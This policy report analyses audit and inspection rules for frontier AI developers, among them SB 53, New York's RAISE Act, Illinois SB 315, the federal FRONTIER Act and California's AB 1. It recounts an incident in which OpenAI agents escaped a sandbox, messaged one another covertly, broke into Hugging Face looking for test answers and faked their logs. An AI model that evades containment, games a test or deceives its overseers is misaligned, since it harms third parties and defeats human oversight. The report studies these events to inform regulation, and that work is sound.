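# Government audit rights over AI companies and the evidence that risk controls work

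## What an audit of an AI company is, and what companies must already report

In an audit of an AI company, people who do not work for the company examine how it builds, tests and guards its AI models. The auditors see things the public cannot, such as internal records and unreleased models, and reach a conclusion that others can rely on. Outside experts already do some of this work in the United States, mostly by private agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and under which the developer can influence when the experts look, what they cover and what they publish. Several laws and bills of 2026 would make audits mandatory. They also raise the practical question of what evidence could show an auditor that a company's protections against a catastrophe work.

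The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training uses more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later training that modifies it. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

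Both laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model has to do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

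A safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes) is the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits those risks. Each measure it takes to prevent harm is a risk control. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses classifiers as a risk control on its public products. These programs recognise and block high-risk hacking activity. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI's researchers switched the classifiers off in the summer of 2026 for an internal test of how well its models could hack. They relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, but the models got out and broke into another company's systems.

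### Four ways to check a risk control

An outsider might want to know whether OpenAI's classifiers protect the public. The available checks differ in who does the checking, what they examine and what kind of conclusion they must reach.

A model evaluation is a test of a model and its safeguards, run by the developer's own staff or outside testers. For example, they might try to get hacking help past the classifiers and measure how often they succeed.

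In a compliance audit, an outside auditor examines a company's records, settings and staff accounts to determine whether it did what its safety framework or the law requires. For example, in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An auditor could settle that dispute by comparing OpenAI's commitment with the documents it published, without judging whether the assessments would have been good.

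In an adequacy assessment, an outside expert judges whether a company's safety measures are enough, using test results and the same records as a compliance audit. A compliance audit can't settle this, because a company can pass one by following a weak framework to the letter. The expert also needs a standard to judge against, and Brundage and colleagues treat meaningful safety standards as a precondition for useful auditing.

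Public officials, or people acting for them, conduct government inspections and have a legal right to enter. They may examine whatever the law allows and may have to judge compliance, adequacy or both. Government inspections are distinctive because an official finding can lead to an order or a penalty.

These checks can produce different results for the same company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's classifiers could have passed every model evaluation without making any difference, because they were turned off. The weakness was in the sandbox and in how the company monitored it. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. Their definition of an audit therefore includes how a company uses models internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

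### What California and New York require

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an audit. Both are systems of self-reporting, and any audit law would build on them.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the security of unreleased models, the risks of internal use and the use of third parties to assess risks. Developers decide what the framework says on each subject. For example, a company must describe its approach to third-party assessment, but the statute sets no minimum amount. Because breaking one's own framework is a violation, developers expose themselves to more liability by promising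 more.

With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of any third-party involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these matters, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years. Employees who work on these risks may report serious concerns to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

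Then there is incident reporting. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
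- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, if someone stole a copy of a frontier model, the developer would not have to file an incident report with the state unless harm followed. The maximum penalty for any violation by a large developer is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in that class. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty.

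New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text copies most of SB 53, including the four kinds of incident and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. It shortens the general reporting deadline to 72 hours after the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

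New York also creates a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers. These developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The New York State Senate gave the office power to write rules, including rules requiring more information after an incident. California's emergency office has no such general power under SB 53; it may only accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's own.

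### The Hugging Face incident

SB 53 faced its first hard test within seven months of taking effect. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for public use, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion from end to end. (An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer to complete a task.) The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

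OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) gives the company's account of the incident. In May, during training of new research models for internal use, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service. One agent reached the internet on 26 May despite the restrictions. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not learn how significant it was. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests. Within days the agents had a new message board and a new way to reach the internet, and they looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

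Arnold and Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI, examined SB 53's definition of an incident in July and concluded that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to tell the state. Three of the four kinds of incident require injury or catastrophic harm, and there was none. The remaining kind, deception, has several conditions.

The first condition is that the model deceived its developer. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that agents had left secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make it much easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI.

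KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the exception for evaluations as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it as covering only tests designed to draw out the deception itself, whereas OpenAI designed its test to draw out hacking skill on set tasks. The wording of the statute favours their reading. The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet, since the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the incident met it.

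Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. METR's findings appeared sixteen days later.

### Why lawmakers wanted more than self-reports

A clear duty to report would not have given officials much information either. An SB 53 incident report contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and a note on whether it involved internal use. According to Arnold and Llerena, officials would have needed to know how strong the sandbox was, whether there had been earlier warnings, how long detection took and how the company planned to restart testing safely.

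The outside investigation did not address several of those questions. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, that period excludes both the first signs in May and the 19 July alert that led to the discovery. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore say very little about the company's conduct, though they could say a great deal about how the models behaved.

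Even the time of discovery is disputed. OpenAI writes that its own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November and announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Someone with access to the alert logs and the correspondence could probably resolve this quickly.

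Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they hold up, they show how little a state can learn from an unwilling company. The caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

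Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing, held by the committee she chairs, that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) presents her December bill as a response to the public's dependence on information that companies volunteer. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the incident, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

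SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits of the leading developers' safety practices. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He may be right, but a yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that went from a first stray message to a break-in at another company in about two months. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want continuous monitoring alongside periodic reviews.

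Not everyone thinks SB 53 failed by not requiring a report in July. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers never meant the law to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026; lead writer Scott Singer), also supports the law's basic design, in which companies devise and disclose their own practices and government bodies verify their claims. It adds that California still needs better means of assessment and enough information about serious incidents. So far, state law covers what companies must disclose in much more detail than how the government will verify it.

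Lawmakers who want outside verification have three options. They can have developers hire private auditors, as in Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. They can have the state assign experts to work inside the companies, as Bauer-Kahan proposes. Or they can use government staff. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have already tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then addressed.

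| Arrangement | Who looks | Who chooses them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The developer's own staff | The developer | SB 53; RAISE Act |
| Auditor hired by the company | A private audit organisation | The developer | Illinois's SB 315; FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
| Evaluator assigned by the state | An outside expert working inside the developer | The state | ASSURE Act (proposed) |
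| Government staff | Public employees | The government | Pre-release testing by the UK and US institutes |

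## Audits by private firms that the developer hires

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it became law in July 2026 and the audits start in 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 for the bill in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

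Much of SB 315 resembles California's SB 53, including the safety framework, the incident reports and the regular summaries of risk from internal use. The main addition is the audit. The act sets rules for the auditor's access, reporting, how long the company must keep the results and what it must publish.

Illinois officials may not get to read the whole audit report. The official one-paragraph summary of the act mentions no right for the state to obtain an unredacted copy, though a summary that short could easily omit one. If the statute has no such right, officials will usually have to rely on the version that the company publishes. The act exempts some information from the state's Freedom of Information Act, so officials evidently expect to hold confidential material, but that material could consist entirely of incident reports and internal-use summaries.

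Some developers may have outside auditors well before 2028. In early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The underlying accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so a company that shows its auditor very little faces no penalty under it. A statute can set the auditor's qualifications, access and report contents. The most detailed attempt to do this so far is a federal bill.

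### Two audits in one bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, cited the incident as one that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

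The bill grew out of a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which the same two sponsors released in June. The draft covered topics from workforce development to international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would have the director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that large developers would have to hire. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the IVOs would check compliance with the law and assess adequacy.

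The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would separate those jobs. Section 4(c) would require a yearly compliance audit of every large frontier developer. Section 5 would also require the very large developers among them to have an IVO continuously assess whether their protections are good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs.

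| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main question | Did the company substantially follow its safety framework? | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation adequate? |
| Auditor's licence | None needed | From the Under Secretary |
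| Frequency | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |

The federal bill would cover a company only if it and its affiliates together exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. The only financial threshold in California's SB 53 is revenue of $500 million a year, so the federal bill would cover some heavily funded companies with modest sales that SB 53 does not. A developer that has no product yet, or that spends $5 billion on models for its own use and earns almost nothing, would not need either audit. The Under Secretary could raise the financial and computing thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training methods made it possible to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

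### The yearly compliance audit

Compliance audits would start a year after enactment, or 90 days after a company becomes a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the audit's result.

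The auditor would be entitled to timely access to the materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. Some of these limits make sense, since a stolen description of a lab's security could help an attacker. But they also weaken the evidence, because an auditor who can't take a copy of an activity log can't run its own analysis elsewhere or produce the log later if the company disputes the finding.

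The report must state whether the company substantially complied with its framework, explain any material deviations and recommend better procedures. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The auditor lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods it used and the kinds of information it reviewed, and the lead auditor signs the report.

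How much this audit can find depends on how specific the company's framework is. If a company promised to test hacking ability only in sandboxes with no internet access, an auditor could check network settings and logs, but a promise of "appropriate isolation" would give the auditor little to check. The FRONTIER Act would leave companies less room for vague promises than SB 53 does, because it would require minimum standards for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The Under Secretary would issue these standards and decide how strict to make them.

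### Licensed assessors of adequacy

An organisation that wants to become an IVO would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan sets out the tests, metrics and methods it will use, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe corrections and check that the company makes them, and who will do the work. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It would be hard to judge all this from a written plan, before the organisation has audited anything.

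The rules must require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on any of these findings:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the industry;
- models it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable mitigation, with an exception if the developer ignored adequate advice;
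- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to meet its obligations under section 5.

An IVO would have "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for its work. The sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*) describes this as access "at any time", which is stronger than the bill's wording. The company could impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The bill lists permitted restrictions on compliance auditors, such as limits on note-taking, but does not repeat that list for IVOs. An IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access.

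These rules might have made a difference after the Hugging Face incident. An IVO could hardly have agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, as METR and Redwood Research did, because the bill requires every assessment to cover risk monitoring and mitigation. It could also have objected that the 18-day limit denied it reasonably necessary access, for which the company could have been fined up to $1 million a day. But the bill has no quick way to settle such a dispute. The IVO could record the limitation and refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an injunction.

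IVO assessments also would not begin soon after the bill became law. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for issuing a licence. The duty to retain an IVO starts a year after the first licensed IVO has the capacity to take on a client. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the rules would be due in late December. If the first licence was then issued on 1 April 2028, the largest companies would have until 1 April 2029 to hire an assessor, and the first report might arrive that autumn.

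### From the report to the public summary

Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's test sandboxes have a route to the internet and that nobody reviews the alerts at weekends. The bill then sets this schedule:

| By | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. |
| Day 14 | The developer tells the IVO in writing how it has carried out, or will carry out, the recommended corrections. |
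| 7 days later, so day 21 at the latest | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. |
| Day 30 | The developer files a post-assessment report with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the IVO's report. |

Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time prevents the developer from negotiating over a draft that the government has not seen, unless the IVO shows the developer a draft earlier.

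The developer might promise on day 14 to close the internet route within two months, and the IVO might answer on day 21 that the developer should stop testing hacking agents until then. The Under Secretary would learn of this disagreement by day 30. The public might not, because the duty to publish covers the IVO's report and a summary of it, but not the later opinion. People could learn that an auditor had found a serious weakness, but not whether the auditor thought the repair was good enough.

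The developer could also keep testing. The bill requires it to respond to recommendations, but I can find no clause that directly requires it to follow them.

 The Under Secretary's rules must say when corrective action is mandatory, so they could close part of this gap.

An IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report once it determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that its recommended corrections would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told the government is no longer accurate. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion. The developer must file the response and the opinion with the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report.

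The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to validate earlier findings, check corrections or examine a significant change in risk, including after a critical safety incident. This power would probably have mattered in July, because the bill counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 requires death or injury. OpenAI would have had a much weaker argument for not reporting, and the government could have sent in an IVO afterwards.

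If an IVO determines that a model's inadequate mitigation poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### What the government could see

The Under Secretary receives each IVO report directly. On request, the Under Secretary and the Attorney General can obtain the unredacted report and its supporting materials from the IVO or the developer. The IVO and the developer must both keep these documents for at least five years.

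These rights depend on what the auditor has done. The FRONTIER Act gives federal officials no right to enter a developer's offices, question its staff or run their own tests on its models. If an IVO never asked for the sandbox alerts from a particular month, those alerts would not be among its supporting materials. To get them, officials would have to order another assessment and rely on an IVO to ask for them.

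A developer that violates certain subsections of section 5 faces a fine of up to $1 million for each day of each violation, so a 30-day refusal to give an IVO access could cost $30 million. But the list of those subsections leaves out the duty to hand over unredacted reports and supporting materials. This may be a lettering mistake, because the list includes a subsection that places no duty on developers (it lets state attorneys general sign up for reports). As written, the Attorney General could seek an injunction against a developer that withheld the materials, but not a fine under that list.

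The text doesn't make clear whether the Under Secretary gets the full report of a compliance audit. Section 4(c)(5) gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access, on request, to the report with the developer's redactions. But section 4(f)(2)(C) requires a developer that redacts any document it publishes under section 4, including the audit report, to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The Under Secretary probably gets the full report, because a developer can obey both clauses, though a developer could argue that the specific clause on audit reports overrides the general one on redactions. The Attorney General, who would have to bring any federal lawsuit, gets only the redacted report on either reading.

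A developer may redact a compliance report to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are largely what the audit is about. It may redact an IVO report for the same reason, but only as much as is reasonably necessary. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has signed up, can ask the Under Secretary to review an IVO report's redactions within 30 days. Section 4 has no matching procedure for compliance reports.

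### Orders to stop using a model

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can act without a referral from an IVO and does not have to act on one.

A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too close. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, so the Secretary might have only five days after the decision to issue a final order.

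A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. Violating either kind of order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

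An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order said otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs. Without that rule, a developer could evade an order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is by definition a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, a "present" risk could therefore include any material risk that exists today, even if the harm is unlikely for years. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly. This matters because the bill's only direct power to stop a model depends on there being an imminent catastrophic risk. On the narrow reading, an IVO could report for months that a company's protections were inadequate while the company kept using the model.

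### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO judges a company against the bill's definition of acceptable mitigation: enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each. One way to put this in symbols is that a model passes if

B > p × H

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe after mitigation, and H is the harm the catastrophe would do.

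A model might have expected benefits of $50 billion a year and one possible catastrophe, an engineered epidemic that kills a million people. If each life counts as $10 million, H is $10 trillion, and the model passes if the yearly probability of the epidemic is below 0.5 percent. If the expected benefits were $500 billion, the limit would be 5 percent. The bill does not require the calculation to be in dollars, but any version of the test allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

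Under the test, a company can also leave out a cheap safeguard. Suppose the probability is 0.4 percent and a $10 million safeguard would reduce it to 0.1 percent. The safeguard would prevent $30 billion of expected harm a year, but the model passes without it. The company would have to add it under a standard that compared the cost of each further safeguard with the harm it prevents.

A model's benefits are worth considering because no general-purpose model is free of risk, and models may help to cure diseases or prevent other disasters. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks. However, a patient who takes a risky drug usually hopes to gain from it, while many people who could die in an AI-assisted epidemic would have gained little from the model and never agreed to the risk.

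The standard is also hard to audit. An IVO's plan must explain how it will assess frameworks, governance, monitoring and mitigation, but not how it will forecast economic or medical benefits. The company that sells the model would probably supply much of those forecasts. If the standard were a fixed maximum probability of catastrophe, the auditor would have to estimate only one very uncertain quantity instead of two.

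### A licence to lose, but few lawsuits to fear

An IVO that held a licence when it assessed a model would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe that the model later caused. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack therefore could not sue the IVO. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from a federal statute on liability for emergency medical countermeasures, and it excludes even extreme carelessness. An IVO that followed the bill and the government's rules has not committed wilful misconduct as a matter of law.

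Immunity makes it easier to find auditors, because a catastrophe could cause losses far beyond the assets of any specialist audit firm, and insurers might refuse to cover them. Liability for more than a firm's assets would also add little deterrence, since the firm would already be bankrupt. But Congress could have capped damages instead of excluding nearly all claims, so that a careless auditor would still have to pay some damages.

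The only remaining threat to the IVO is the loss of its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a model that the IVO verified fails to achieve acceptable mitigation, even if no catastrophe follows. To keep it, the IVO must show that it identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make them, not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

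This could punish IVOs for reporting their own mistakes. Suppose an IVO approves a company's protections in March, discovers in May that it missed a flaw, and files a supplemental report within the week. The company repairs the flaw immediately, but the model still failed to achieve acceptable mitigation between March and May, for reasons other than the company ignoring advice. On a literal reading, the Under Secretary must revoke the IVO's licence. An IVO in that position would have a strong reason to persuade itself that the flaw was minor. Knowingly hiding the flaw would be a separate violation, but officials might never discover it. Congress could fix this by protecting IVOs that used sound methods and promptly reported their own mistakes.

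The rule also gives an IVO a reason to record every weakness it can think of, since a documented warning may later save its licence. Long lists of minor warnings could make the serious ones harder to notice. It also isn't clear when an IVO has "verified" a model, because section 5 has the IVO assess a company's framework and practices but doesn't describe a step in which it approves a particular model.

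California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have given legal protection to developers. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and the developer of a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries. That would have given developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The FRONTIER Act instead protects the IVO and does not change the developer's own liability.

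### Supporters, critics and the new Congress

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. It wants competing verifiers who can improve their methods while the government holds them to a single public standard. The bill leaves audit methods open. Whether competition would improve them depends on what developers look for in an auditor, and a developer may prefer one that finds less.

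Nat Purser, US policy director at AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft but called the July bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Purser praised its auditing provisions and its narrower limits on state law but still wanted improvements. Others had also criticized the draft. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

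Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the July bill a meaningful step but raises an objection from the accounting profession, that oversight begins too late unless records are made at the time and verification is truly independent. The bill requires companies and IVOs to keep assessment reports and their supporting materials, but it has no general rule about which logs a developer must create while training and testing a model. An auditor could therefore have full access to a company's records and find that the important ones were never made.

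OpenAI asked California for stronger rules after the Hugging Face incident and has accepted external auditors under the White House accord. That commitment is less demanding than the FRONTIER Act, which would add licensing, deadlines and fines.

H.R. 9925 has almost no time left, because it will lapse if it does not become law before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only its introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. If the bill lapses, sponsors would have to reintroduce it under a new number and start over in committee.

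Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan already has a revised version of the July bill. The new version would not override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep any audit rules that go further. Obernolte has not signed on, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues also describe a competing bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the MONITOR Act, which also relies on IVOs but would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. A bad audit could therefore keep a model off the market without anyone having to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

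## Inspections by evaluators the government appoints

California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would have the state assign outside experts, known as embedded evaluators, to work inside the largest developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, and it is not yet law. Under Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer picks its own auditor.

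AB 1 would amend and rename SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas as a co-author of the bill and Attorney General Rob Bonta's Department of Justice as a co-sponsor. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), and one way to make them take effect sooner is an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. If AB 1 passed in September 2027 without one, it would normally apply from January 2028, the year audits begin in Illinois.

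### Which companies AB 1 covers and what they must do

AB 1 would lower SB 53's threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 training operations to 10^25, Mowshowitz reports. It would also define a large developer by its spending instead of its revenue, with a threshold of $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would therefore get an evaluator, although the revenue tests in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude it.

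Evaluators need requirements to check developers against. SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. AB 1 would require developers to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. It would also count recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, as a catastrophic risk.

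If "internal use" means using a finished model, a company could comply with AB 1 and still finish its risk assessment after problems had started. OpenAI's agents, for example, started leaving one another messages in May 2026, while the company was still training the research models behind them. An evaluator already monitoring the training could look for such problems without waiting for the assessment.

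AB 1 would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026, and it would shorten the deadlines for reporting one:

| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Lives at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |

OpenAI dates the alert to 19 July. A 24-hour reporting deadline starting then would have expired at about the time the company learned whom its agents had attacked. Its first report would have contained little detail, but the state would have known about the incident before the public did. Under a 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have waited until 3 August to report.

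A shorter deadline would not have helped with the first signs in late May, because the time allowed starts only when someone at the company recognises an incident.

California's Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one, according to Bauer-Kahan's office. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) adds that an order could suspend a model's training, use or release. Officials might use the power to order disclosure more. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI handed over little in response to its subpoenas, and an agency trying to contain an incident can't wait months for a court to decide what the company must disclose.

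The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders require an imminent catastrophic risk. Bauer-Kahan's office describes AB 1's orders in terms of critical safety incidents, which would be easier to establish than a predicted risk because they have already happened.

### What an embedded evaluator would need

AB 1 has a section on the logistics of embedded evaluators, but Bauer-Kahan's summary gives only the central feature, that the state assigns them. It doesn't explain who would qualify, who would pay them, which systems and meetings they could access, who would receive their reports or what they would have to keep secret. Several groups published their own answers to these questions in September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for embedded evaluators.

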